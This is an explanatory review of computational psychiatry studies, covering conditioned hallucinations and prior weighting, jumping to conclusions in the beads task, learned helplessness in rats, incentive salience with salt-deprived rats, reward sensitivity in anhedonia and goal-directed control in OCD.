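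Participants listened for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The researchers had first measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to detect it. Early in the 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tone was usually loud enough to hear, so participants learned that it came with the checkerboard. Later, the tone was fainter or absent on more and more trials. Reporting a tone on a silent trial counted as a conditioned hallucination. Every group had some, but voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, had more and were more confident that they had heard the tone.

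Powers and colleagues fitted a version of the hierarchical Gaussian filter, the kind of learning rule that also won the comparison in the Paris study of PTSD. It tracks three beliefs: whether a tone is present on this trial, how strongly the checkerboard goes with a tone, and how quickly that link is changing. Another number, ν (the Greek letter nu), sets the weight of the prior against the evidence. In simplified form:

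belief in a tone = (ν × expectation + evidence) / (ν + 1)

The evidence is the person's probability of detecting a sound of that loudness, which is 0 on a silent trial. At ν = 1, expectation and evidence count equally, and above 1 expectation counts for more. A softmax rule then turns the belief into a probability of saying "yes". The table applies the formula to three imaginary listeners.

| Listener | Expectation | ν | Belief on a silent trial | With a faint tone (0.25) | With a clear tone (0.75) |
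|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Gives the expectation more weight | 0.6 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Has a stronger expectation | 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Giving the expectation more weight raises belief in a tone on silent and faint trials, where the evidence falls short of the expectation, but not when the tone is clear, whereas a stronger expectation raises belief on every trial. The voice-hearers said "yes" more often than other participants only on silent trials and those with the faintest tones, which is the pattern that extra weight would produce. Their fitted weight, ν, was also higher, again regardless of diagnosis. But their fitted belief in the link between checkerboard and tone was stronger too, so both differences may have contributed to the extra "yes" responses.

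Psychosis was associated with another part of the fitted model. Participants with psychosis were less sensitive to how the link changed during the task, whether or not they heard voices. A simple count of false reports would not have shown this difference.

Voice-hearers might just be readier to say "yes". A standard analysis of their hits and false alarms found that they needed less evidence to say it, but this analysis can't distinguish a changed perception from a changed willingness to report one. Powers and colleagues answer that the groups did not differ in the part of the fitted model that turns beliefs into responses. They also found that brain regions that respond to real tones were more active when participants falsely reported a tone than when they correctly reported silence. This supports the view that they heard a tone, although expecting one could perhaps activate the same regions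 without the person hearing anything. In an older experiment that Fry and colleagues describe, participants who thought their jobs depended on judging a screen's colour had more conditioned hallucinations than people in a similar study without that threat. It is unclear whether their perception differed or only their answers.

In *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts* (2024), del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues gave the task to 66 people with synaesthesia, in whom one sensation sets off another, so that the letter A might always look red. The researchers predicted that synaesthetes would resemble voice-hearers. They did report about as many absent tones as the voice-hearers in an earlier study, but they also reported more tones than their controls at every loudness. In the fitted model, this was explained by stronger and longer-lasting expectations. There was no clear difference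 in ν, though the statistical test was too weak to show whether the synaesthetes' ν was normal. The synaesthetes and voice-hearers therefore differed in both the fitted numbers and the plain counts of "yes" at each loudness, even though a clinician might have explained the two groups in the same way.

The main finding has held up in larger samples. *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022) compared 249 people who hallucinated with 209 who did not. People whose recent hallucinations were more severe made more false reports, and a heavier prior accounted for this relationship. When 40 of the hallucinating participants repeated the task later, their prior weighting had changed along with how often they had auditory hallucinations, which a fixed habit of saying "yes" would not explain.

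In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and ran the task online with 447 people from the general population. People more prone to hallucinations again made more false reports and had a higher ν. But the effect was small. People one standard deviation higher in proneness had a ν about an eighth of a standard deviation higher on average, which is far too little to tell one person's susceptibility from another's.

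### Jumping to conclusions

In the beads task, a participant sees two jars. One contains 85 red beads and 15 black ones, and the other has the opposite mixture. An experimenter secretly picks a jar and shows beads from it one at a time until the participant decides which jar it is. People with psychosis ask for fewer beads than healthy people, and those with delusions ask for fewer than those without, according to a meta-analysis that *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* summarises. Researchers usually call deciding after one or two beads "jumping to conclusions", and many think it helps delusions to form because a person who stops gathering evidence early will accept implausible ideas.

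Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to each jar. If the jars are equally likely at the start and the first n beads are all red, then:

P(mostly red jar) = 0.85ⁿ / (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ)

This comes to 0.85 after one bead, 0.97 after two and 0.99 after three. Someone who stops after two red beads will be right 97% of the time. Whether stopping there is a mistake depends on how much they lose by drawing another bead and how much they lose by answering wrongly.

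Suppose a right answer wins 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. Deciding after one red bead is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70 points on average. Drawing exactly one more bead doesn't raise this average, because a red bead leaves the answer unchanged and a black one makes the odds even. A participant who also draws a third bead when the first two differ wins about 88 points on average, before any deduction for the extra beads. This plan takes an average of 1.26 extra beads, so the additional 18 points justify it only if the deduction is less than about 14 points per bead. Somebody who minded each extra bead as much as losing 20 points, perhaps because needing more help is embarrassing, would do best to stop after one.

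An early decision could reflect a high felt cost of information, or it could mean that errors matter less to the participant. If the stakes felt half as large, the break-even cost would fall from 14 points to 7. Noisy choice would also produce early decisions, because picking a jar at random ends the trial, while asking for another bead at random only prolongs it. Finally, the participant might give each bead too much weight, which is the only one of these four explanations that involves a fault in how evidence changes belief. Someone who counted every bead twice would be 97% sure after one.

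*Bayesian modelling of Jumping-to-Conclusions bias in delusional patients* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2011) tested an idea that many clinicians found plausible, that patients expect gathering information to be more burdensome. Moutoussis and colleagues fitted two models to existing data from patients and healthy controls. One of the models looks ahead, as in the calculation above, with one number for how burdensome drawing a bead feels and another for noise. They had expected the burden to be higher for patients, but concluded that an overestimated burden was unlikely to be the explanation. Noisier choice better explained the difference between the groups.

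The failure may not apply to everyone with psychosis. Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, pointed out that the patients in the 2011 analysis had long-standing schizophrenia, which can impair thinking in general and make choices noisier. The classic task also gives no points for answers and has no penalty for drawing beads. They therefore recruited 31 people in the early stages of psychosis, nearly all of them not taking antipsychotic drugs, and 31 matched volunteers.

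Participants in their version watched fish from one of two lakes, where the colours were mixed 60 to 40, and could ask for up to 20 fish. In the first block, they learned only whether they were right. In the second, a right answer won 100 points and a wrong one lost 100. In the third, they also lost 5 points for every fish after the first, and in the fourth, this deduction grew by 5 points with each fish. An ideal player would take an average of 20, 20, 3.5 and 1 fish in the four blocks.

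The patients took fewer fish overall, but the difference between the groups shrank as fish became more expensive. Participants still took more fish than the ideal player in the most expensive block, so the difference didn't shrink because they could go no lower. In the block without points or prices, the fit gave patients a higher felt cost (p = 0.007), while the difference in noise was marginal (p = 0.07). Among the patients, more severe psychotic symptoms correlated with a higher felt cost (0.6) but not reliably with noise (0.27).

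Ermakova and colleagues conclude that early-psychosis patients jump to conclusions because information feels costly, and not primarily because they choose noisily. Their experiment is evidence against purely random choice, which would have ignored the prices, but weaker evidence against a mixture of cost and noise, because a noisy participant still responds to prices, only less sharply. The felt cost is also hard to separate from indifference to errors. In their equations, halving the value of being right has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling both the felt cost and the noise. In the block without points, that value was whatever each participant placed on being right.

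The idea that patients overweight evidence has less support so far. *A Bayesian model of the jumping-to-conclusions bias and its relationship to psychopathology* uses a fitted model to estimate how much weight people give each bead. In two online studies, people with more delusion-like ideas changed their beliefs less in response to the beads, the opposite of what overweighting implies.

Patients and controls may also have had different reasons to hurry, and no fitted model can exclude this explanation if nobody records the relevant facts. A patient on a ward who wants to get back to lunch, for example, will find gathering more information burdensome for reasons unrelated to delusions. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* notes that in a meta-analysis of 35 beads studies, only three clearly reported the testing conditions and only two fully described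 how they paid participants.

Fitting models has therefore not settled why patients decide early, but it has changed the candidate explanations. The two with the most support concern what patients want to avoid and how consistently they choose, whereas early decisions had looked like a fault of belief.

### Priors that are too strong or too weak

Powers and colleagues attribute hallucinations to priors that are too strong. Other researchers have argued that people with psychosis have priors that are too weak, so ordinary events surprise them and these surprises lead to false perceptions. If researchers can choose either explanation after seeing the results, the theory can fit nearly any result.

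Part of the trouble is that ν is a ratio of precisions. In these theories, the *precision* of a prior or of sensory evidence is its weight, roughly how reliable the person's brain treats it as being. A prior with precision 2 and senses with precision 1 give the same ratio as a prior with precision 1 and senses with precision 0.5. The prior therefore shifts perception equally far in both cases, though the first person has an unusually strong prior and the second has poor hearing. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* treats overly precise priors and unreliable senses as complementary routes to the same false perception.

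The two people should still differ in other ways. Poor senses make real sounds harder to detect, and someone with less precise information overall should be less confident. Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors*, looked for these signs in 88 people without a psychotic illness, who listened for a voice saying a nonsense word such as "dob". False reports were again associated with a higher ν. But people with recent hallucination-like experiences also needed a louder voice to detect it, missed more of the clearest voices and tended to be less confident. This suggests poor sensory evidence is at least part of the explanation.

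Other studies had different results. The voice-hearers tested by Powers and colleagues were *more* confident in their false reports, and they still made more of them after the researchers allowed for differences in hearing thresholds. Martin and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found almost no correlation between proneness and threshold (0.06). Both studies used pure tones, so the sensory problem may be specific to speech. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that they made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and their result needs repeating.

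Many researchers think psychedelic drugs weaken priors, so people who have used them should have offered a clear test. In *Persisting perceptual abnormalities in psychedelic users are associated with conditioned hallucinations* (2026), Greenwald, Waade and colleagues gave a visual version of the task to 186 such people. Those with lasting perceptual disturbances made more false reports. Of the fitted parameters, only decision noise was clearly higher with both past and current disturbances, while the evidence for a higher relative weight on the prior was equivocal. The researchers say this is what one would expect if priors and sensory evidence had both become more precise. They may be right, but the relative weight alone cannot test this explanation, because it is the same when both precisions rise in proportion as when neither changes.

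Many theorists reconcile strong and weak priors by assigning them to different levels, for example weak expectations about simple sounds and strong ones about the overall situation. But the same result can sometimes be described as either a strong or a weak prior. Powers and colleagues write that the patients' failure to register a changing link in the 2017 study could reflect a strong prior that such links are fixed or a weak prior about how much they change, and the data are not enough to decide between these descriptions.

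Which symptom a person has may also matter. In *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs*, a study of people without a diagnosis, participants more prone to hallucinations than to delusions benefited more from prior knowledge when picking out figures in ambiguous images, while those more prone to delusions benefited less. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* suggests that some contradictions arise because certain experiments supply the expectation, while others rely on expectations participants already have.

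Researchers can tell implemented versions of the two theories apart if they specify in advance which expectation is too strong or too weak, and measure sensory precision separately. *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* describes such a design, in which participants reproduced time intervals. People tend to bias their reproductions towards the average of the intervals they have recently experienced. The researchers varied the spread of the intervals, which changes how reliable the expectation is, and used another task to measure how finely each person could distinguish durations. Under this design, poor timing and an overly strong expectation would produce different patterns of error.

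### Helplessness in dogs and rats

An experiment on rats, with no fitted equations, produced a clearer result than any of these studies. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recounts the history behind it. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not control. When the dogs could later escape shocks, they did not. The accepted explanation was that the dogs had come to believe that outcomes did not depend on what they did, and so stopped trying. Researchers came to use this passivity as a model of human depression.

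On a rival account, passivity may be an animal's default response to prolonged shock rather than something it learns. The animal can instead learn that it has *control*, and this suppresses the passivity. For decades, nobody could tell the two accounts apart, because they predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

The two accounts differ about an animal that can end its shocks. If helplessness has to be learned, such an animal learns nothing harmful and needs no protection. If passivity is the default, the animal stays active only because something suppresses that default. The second account attributed this suppression to the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Amat and colleagues silenced this region in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end their shocks, then tested them in a new escape task the next day.

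| Experience of the rats | Learned expectation predicts | Default passivity predicts | Behaviour in a later escape task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not end the shocks | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| Could end the shocks | Escape | Escape | Escape |
| Could end the shocks, region silenced | Escape | Passive | Passive |

The silenced rats were as passive as rats that had never had control. They had learned to use the wheel, so silencing the region had not stopped them from noticing that it worked. Forgetting this by the next day would not explain their passivity either. On the older theory, an animal becomes helpless by learning that its actions make no difference, and the rats would not learn that by forgetting that the wheel worked.

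Maier and Seligman concluded from this experiment, and from later work on the same brain circuit, that their original theory was backwards. The animal that escaped had learned something about the world. For decades, researchers had explained the passive animal's behaviour by a belief, but the animal could be passive without it.

Extrapolation cannot explain the rat's failure because, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, a rat has not read a description of it.

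### Whether the experiments can prove the theory wrong

Some philosophers object that the experiments on patients are set up to confirm the framework behind them. Researchers start from the textbook definition of a delusion, a belief held rigidly against the evidence. They design a task whose correct answer follows from Bayes' theorem and try to remove every other influence on behaviour. They then describe any departure from that answer as a fault in processing, find that it correlates with symptoms, and present it as the cause. Experiments designed this way could not show that delusions are something other than faulty inference. The tasks with jars and tones also leave out what a delusion is about, which may be what matters most to the person who has it.

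The objection is too strong if it means that nothing in these studies can fail, because some of their predictions did. Moutoussis and colleagues expected a higher cost of information, and Del Rio and colleagues expected synaesthetes to resemble voice-hearers, but neither group found what it expected. Martin and colleagues had registered two rival predictions, that pictures of spiders would produce more false reports than pictures of flowers, or fewer. Neither prediction held overall, and the pictures did not significantly change the weight of the prior.

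However, the way the spider study explained its failed prediction gives the critics some support. People who feared spiders seemed to make more false reports early in the task and fewer later on. Martin and colleagues proposed that fear speeds up both the learning and the unlearning of an expectation, which is another explanation in terms of priors. They acknowledge that they thought of it afterwards, and suggest testing it by starting with a weak link between picture and tone and strengthening it later. Until someone runs that test, the failed prediction does little to weaken the framework.

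To test the Bayesian framework itself, researchers have to compare it with theories of a different kind. Henco, Diaconescu and colleagues (2020), in *Aberrant computational mechanisms of social learning and decision-making*, did this with 116 people, including patients with depression, schizophrenia and borderline personality disorder. Participants chose between two cards while an animated face glanced at one of them. The researchers fitted the hierarchical filter alongside two non-Bayesian learning rules, one of them the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so the results could have favoured a non-Bayesian account. Benrimoh and colleagues, by contrast, compared two versions of the same filter and found them almost even, with exceedance probabilities of 0.514 and 0.486. Such a comparison can improve the details of a theory but can't show that people use priors in this way.

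The complaint about content is harder to answer with the existing tasks. Barnby, Dayan and Bell, in *Formalising social representation to explain psychiatric symptoms*, accept that the "beliefs" in such models are probability distributions needed for making inferences, and need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense. An expectation about a tone changes with evidence and affects what people report, but in the task it guides only one kind of decision, whereas someone who believes that the neighbours are plotting may change the locks, stop answering the door and call the police. Barnby and colleagues propose fitting models of how people represent others' intentions to games in which two players' choices affect each other's rewards, partly to study why psychosis so often involves people who are not there.

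## Patient and animal studies of motivation: wanting, loss of interest and habit

One of the better-supported explanations of early decisions in the beads task is that patients want to avoid the burden of gathering evidence. But wants are no easier to infer from behaviour than beliefs are. An animal that approaches a lever may want what the lever signals, or it may be acting on a value it learned long ago. A depressed person who stops seeing friends may find their company less rewarding, or may be slow to learn which evenings out are worthwhile. Someone who washes their hands until the skin breaks may be trying to prevent an illness, or may be repeating a routine that no longer serves a purpose.

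### A cue for disgusting salt

Many theories of learning, including the value learner described earlier, explain an animal's attraction to a cue by what followed that cue in the past. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues think this leaves out the animal's current state. They call this attraction *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks, and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. In their view, the brain recalculates "wanting" each time the animal encounters the cue, from what the animal has learned and what its body needs.

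The two theories usually make the same predictions, because what was good last week is generally still good today. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where their predictions differ. They taught 12 rats that one metal lever, which entered the cage with a sound, came before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquids went straight into the mouth through an implanted tube, because rats won't usually drink such strong brine. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

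After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid, so the rats could not learn that brine now tasted good. They approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed, which rules out a general burst of activity. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost at least part of its attraction, although they had not tasted brine of that strength since the day of the test.

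A short calculation shows why stored value cannot explain this. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, simulate a cue for something nasty whose value after t pairings is:

V = −1.3 × (1 − e^(−t/3))

After ten pairings, V is about −1.25. A rat guided only by this value should still turn away when it first sees the lever in its new state. Seeing the lever with nothing after it would move the value towards zero but never above it. If the rat tastes the brine, finds it worth +1.3 and learns at the same speed as before, the stored value rises to −0.53 after one taste, −0.01 after two and +0.36 after three. The rat should therefore start to approach at about the third taste, but the real rats approached before the first.

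Zhang and colleagues leave the stored value alone and combine it with a number for the body's state, κ (the Greek letter kappa). For a cue that comes just before its outcome, one version of their equation is:

"wanting" = V + ln κ

During training κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and "wanting" equals the stored value. If sodium shortage raises κ to 5, "wanting" rises from −1.25 to −1.25 + 1.61 = +0.36 with no new learning. Any κ above about 3.5 would turn avoidance into approach. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt doesn't change "wanting" for the sugar lever.

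Another version multiplies V by κ. It suits a rat that finds sugar more attractive when hungry, but here it would give −6.3 and predict that the salt-starved rats flee faster. Zhang and colleagues say that the right version depends on the situation. This makes the theory easier to fit than it looks, because the equation doesn't specify how large κ should be or when to add instead of multiply. An observer who chose both after watching the rats could explain almost any change in how attractive a cue is. The equation could still be proved wrong on timing, because it requires the change to come at the first sight of the cue. Adding can also be distinguished from multiplying by a negative number. If three cues signalled weak, medium and strong brine, adding the same amount to each would keep their order, with the cue for strong brine still the least attractive, while multiplying by a negative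 number would make it the most attractive.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a first cue signalled a second, which signalled sugar. A brain signal that tracks news about reward should be strongest at the first cue, one that tracks "wanting" at the second, which is nearest the reward, and one that tracks pleasure at the sugar itself. The researchers gave some rats repeated doses of amphetamine, which makes the brain's dopamine system more excitable, and recorded from the ventral pallidum, a deep brain region that helps turn motivation into action. Amphetamine selectively strengthened the response to the second cue. This is better evidence for a separate "wanting" signal than the salt result alone, because the three theories predicted different results.

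Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that planning from memory does not easily explain why the salt-starved rats went to the lever, because the rats' only memories of strong brine were unpleasant. In some earlier experiments, rats newly short of sodium did not repeat actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it again. Dayan and Berridge propose that the cue makes the brain recall what follows, the taste of salt, and that the brain then values this taste according to the body's current state. The result therefore counts against theories in which the brain stores only a value for the cue, but leaves open several in which it stores which outcome the cue predicts.

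The nibbling also brought the rats nothing, since the lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge think this kind of approach behaviour would probably continue even if it made a bad outcome more likely. So the rats' behaviour changed with the current value of an outcome, as a want requires, but nobody showed that the rats acted in order to get that outcome. "Wanting" in Berridge's sense can occur without a want in the sense used for the coding agent.

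How the brain does this is less certain. Berridge's theory gives a leading role to dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. But a later study, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, reports that blocking dopamine receptors there did not affect rats' appetite for salt. Other researchers have replaced the adjustable κ with an explicit account of need. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a value learner also tracks how far the body is from its healthy balance, so the same taste of salt is worth more to an animal that lacks salt. This kind of theory is easier to refute because researchers can measure the shortage before they look at the behaviour.

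### Loss of interest in depression

Psychiatrists call a loss of interest or pleasure *anhedonia*, and it is one of the main symptoms of depression. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, asked which part of a value learner would have to change to produce it. They added a number for *reward sensitivity*, ρ (the Greek letter rho), to the learning rule:

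V ← V + α(ρr − V)

A person with a low ρ places little value on a reward when it arrives, while a person with a low learning rate, α, values it as much as ever but is slow to learn to expect it next time. Huys and colleagues thought the two problems would probably have different causes and need different treatments.

The two faults are distinct in the equation but harder to tell apart from behaviour. The table compares two imaginary people who keep getting rewards from one option. It shows each person's probability of choosing that option over one they value at zero, with an inverse temperature of 1.

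| Rewards in a row | Sensitive but slow (ρ = 4, α = 0.1) | Insensitive but quick (ρ = 2, α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The first reward moves both estimates by the same amount, α × ρ = 0.4. A short experiment can therefore measure the product of α and ρ much more precisely than either number alone, and a fit that overestimates one will tend to underestimate the other. The two can be distinguished only late in learning, when the estimates level off at ρ.

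Reward sensitivity is also hard to distinguish from the inverse temperature. If the estimates start at zero, doubling the reward sensitivity ρ doubles every estimate, which has the same effect on choices as doubling the inverse temperature. Halving how much somebody cares about the money therefore changes their choices in the same way as halving how strictly they follow their preferences. Researchers have to fit only one of the two numbers, and Huys and colleagues called the one they fitted sensitivity.

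The data came from six earlier experiments with 313 people and 392 sessions. In each trial, participants saw a cartoon face without a mouth. A mouth then appeared for a tenth of a second, and they reported whether it was long or short. The two lengths differed by only a millimetre or two, so participants often had to guess. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% of the time for the other, and most people come to favour the better-paid answer when unsure. The fitted model had a separate number for how well participants followed the instruction to report what they saw, which should have separated inattention from insensitivity to reward.

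People who scored higher on an anhedonia questionnaire had a lower sensitivity, ρ, but the learning rate, α, showed no such relationship. The two fitted numbers correlated at −0.41, partly because of the trade-off between them. Huys and colleagues therefore simulated their whole dataset 70 times from the fitted values and refitted it, and the link between anhedonia and sensitivity was usually still there. A low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on the dopamine system, mainly lowered the learning rate rather than sensitivity.

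The comparison between depressed and healthy groups is less convincing. A model in which the groups differed in sensitivity was favoured by more than 20 to 1 over one in which they differed in learning rate. But neither was favoured by more than about 3 to 1 over a model with no difference between the groups. If the groups do differ, it is probably in sensitivity rather than learning rate, but the comparison gives little reason to think they differ. Also, the questionnaire is about pleasure, while ρ measures the influence of past rewards on choice. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that ρ is closer to "wanting", and that several studies have found no link between such questionnaires and how pleasant people say sugar water tastes.

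Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, collected 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. When they averaged the published parameter estimates in the usual way, patients' inverse temperature was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than controls', and no learning rate differed reliably between the groups. However, the studies used different tasks and equations, and no fitted parameter appeared in all of them.

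So they used each study's equations and fitted values to simulate how its participants would have behaved in five new tasks, which is possible only with an implemented model. They then fitted one common set of equations to all the simulated choices. The difference in inverse temperature nearly vanished (0.003 standard deviations). Instead, patients learned faster from punishments, by 0.107 standard deviations, and very slightly more slowly from rewards.

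The two methods gave different answers from the same studies. Pike and Robinson prefer the second and base advice for therapists on it. If patients change course too quickly after something bad happens, a therapist might teach them to pause before reacting, and spend less effort on making the bad event feel less bad. The result is weak support for this advice. A difference of 0.107 means that a randomly chosen patient has a higher learning rate for punishment than a randomly chosen healthy person about 53% of the time. The interval around it, 0.107 to 0.108, is narrow because the researchers could simulate millions of choices, which does not increase the number of people studied. Their procedure also recovered differences in sensitivity poorly, so it could have missed the effect that Huys and colleagues reported. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*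 notes that the two analyses also differ in that Pike and Robinson included patients with anxiety disorders as well as depression.

Later studies also disagree. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* reports that depressed participants with greater anhedonia learned more slowly from rewards but were more sensitive to outcomes, the reverse of the earlier finding. Errors in fitting would also tend to push these two estimates in opposite directions. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports that people with anhedonic traits learned from reward and punishment about as well as others. It also quotes a meta-analysis in which depression had its largest effect (0.64 standard deviations) on tasks that measure a bias towards the better-paid answer, like the one with the mouths, and about half that effect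 on reinforcement learning in general. Something about reward does seem to differ in depression, but the evidence does not yet show whether it is the value of a reward or the speed of learning about it.

### Compulsions and habits

Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, argue that compulsions may give rise to the beliefs that seem to explain them. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often say that they wash or check to prevent some harm, and many therapists treat the belief about harm as the root of the problem. Gillan and Robbins suggest instead that a person who cannot stop washing may come to believe in contamination because it makes sense of the washing. If they are right, the reason a patient gives is sincere but did not cause the behaviour.

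The standard test is *outcome devaluation*. Researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less appealing by letting the rat eat until it is full or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. Afterwards they let the rat press again but deliver no food. The rat should slow down at once if it presses to get the food, but carry on if the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing by itself. Researchers withhold the food because a rat that received it after each press could learn during the test that pressing now has a bad result. The salt experiment uses the same design but makes the outcome more valuable instead, and researchers can adapt it for AI agents.

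In *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, 21 patients with OCD and 30 healthy people learned by trial and error which responses earned points. When some outcomes stopped being worth anything, the patients kept responding for them more often than the healthy group did. Gillan and Robbins report that the patients also knew less about which response led to which outcome, and that those who knew least were the worst at stopping. The continued responding may therefore not be habit, since someone who never learned what a response brings cannot tell that it has become pointless.

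A later experiment dealt with this problem. For *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), Claire Gillan and colleagues attached electrodes to both wrists of each participant. One picture warned of a shock to the left wrist and another of a shock to the right, and pressing the correct pedal prevented the shock. After long training, the experimenters disconnected one electrode and told participants it would deliver no more shocks. According to *Failure Modes of the Will*, an editorial on this line of research, patients were more than four times as likely as healthy people to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected side.

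It seems unlikely that the patients kept pressing because they doubted the experimenters and still believed they were in danger. When asked afterwards, they reported no greater expectation of a shock than the healthy group did, and their skin responses showed no greater alarm. Both groups had also been able to stop in a similar test before the long training, so the patients understood the task. Those who kept pressing described an urge to do so. The expectation ratings came after the test, however, so they could have missed a brief fear.

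It remains unclear whether patients form unusually strong habits or are unusually bad at overriding ordinary ones, and either would produce the extra presses. In one study that Gillan and Robbins review, participants chose between wheels that showed possible winnings and their probabilities, and no choice was repeated often enough to become a habit. Healthy people chose partly to avoid outcomes they would regret, which requires comparing what each option might bring. Patients did this less, even though they found regret more unpleasant, which suggests weak goal-directed control. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* cites a finding that also suggests this, in which patients failed to adjust their actions when these no longer caused an outcome, despite reporting that they had noticed the change.

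### Planning in two steps

In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) used the two-step task to measure planning in a much larger number of people. A participant first picks one of two pictures. The left picture leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and to an orange one otherwise, and the right picture does the opposite. On the second screen the participant picks again and may win 25 cents. The chances of winning drift slowly, so participants win more if they keep track of which screen is currently better.

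The informative trials are those in which a choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose a participant picks the left picture, lands on the orange screen against the odds, and wins. Someone who just repeats what paid off will pick left again, while someone who plans will pick right, because orange is now the better screen and the right picture is more likely to lead to it. If the win raises the value of orange from 0.5 to 0.75 and blue stays at 0.5, the right picture is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, and the left is worth 0.575.

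| Result of the last trial | Repeats what paid off | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same picture | Same picture |
| Unusual screen, win | Same picture | Other picture |
| Usual screen, no win | Other picture | Other picture |
| Unusual screen, no win | Other picture | Same picture |

Researchers call planning "model-based" because the planner consults an internal model of the task, and they call the alternative "model-free". Most people's choices look like a mixture of the two columns. Each person's planning score measures how much their choice to stay or switch depends on the win and the screen in combination.

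In a first online sample of 548 people from the general population, planning scores were 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in obsessive-compulsive symptoms, though this was only just significant (p = 0.049). A second sample of 1,413 people showed the same association. Scores were also lower in people with symptoms of eating disorders, alcohol addiction and impulsivity, but not in people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or apathy. The researchers then ignored the diagnostic labels and grouped questionnaire items whose answers were correlated. One group, which they named "compulsive behavior and intrusive thought", predicted weaker planning better than any single questionnaire did, with a 17% drop per standard deviation.

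*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* found a similar result in 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Weaker planning was associated with self-reported compulsivity but not with a diagnosis of OCD. This is one of the more solid links in the field between performance on a task and a kind of symptom, and it does not follow psychiatry's diagnostic categories.

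Two papers raise doubts about what the tasks measure, and so about what the link means. Animals form habits through long practice, so more training ought to make people less sensitive to devaluation. One human study had found this, comparing one day of training with three. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce the effect. Two used versions of the shock-avoidance task, one used a task with points like the one given to the 21 patients, and two repeated the original human study. If extra practice does not make people in these experiments less flexible, their failures to stop are weak evidence of habits built by practice. De Wit and colleagues, Gillan among them, concluded that compulsive people's failures more likely reflect poor goal-directed control.

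Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, questioned the evidence that people's choices in this task are partly model-free. They simulated agents that only planned, but with a mistaken idea of how the task worked, and standard analyses classified them as partly model-free. For instance, someone who thinks the left picture is lucky will pick it again after a win, regardless of how the win came about, and is acting sensibly on a false belief. They also found that many real participants misunderstood the task, and that people given fuller instructions planned almost all the time.

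A low planning score could therefore mean weak planning, or good planning based on a misunderstanding of the task. Gillan and colleagues controlled for age, gender and IQ, which makes it less likely that compulsive people understood the task less well, but none of these variables shows whether a person understood the instructions. Experimenters can easily check this by asking participants to explain the task, or teaching it until they can, and then seeing whether the link with compulsivity remains.

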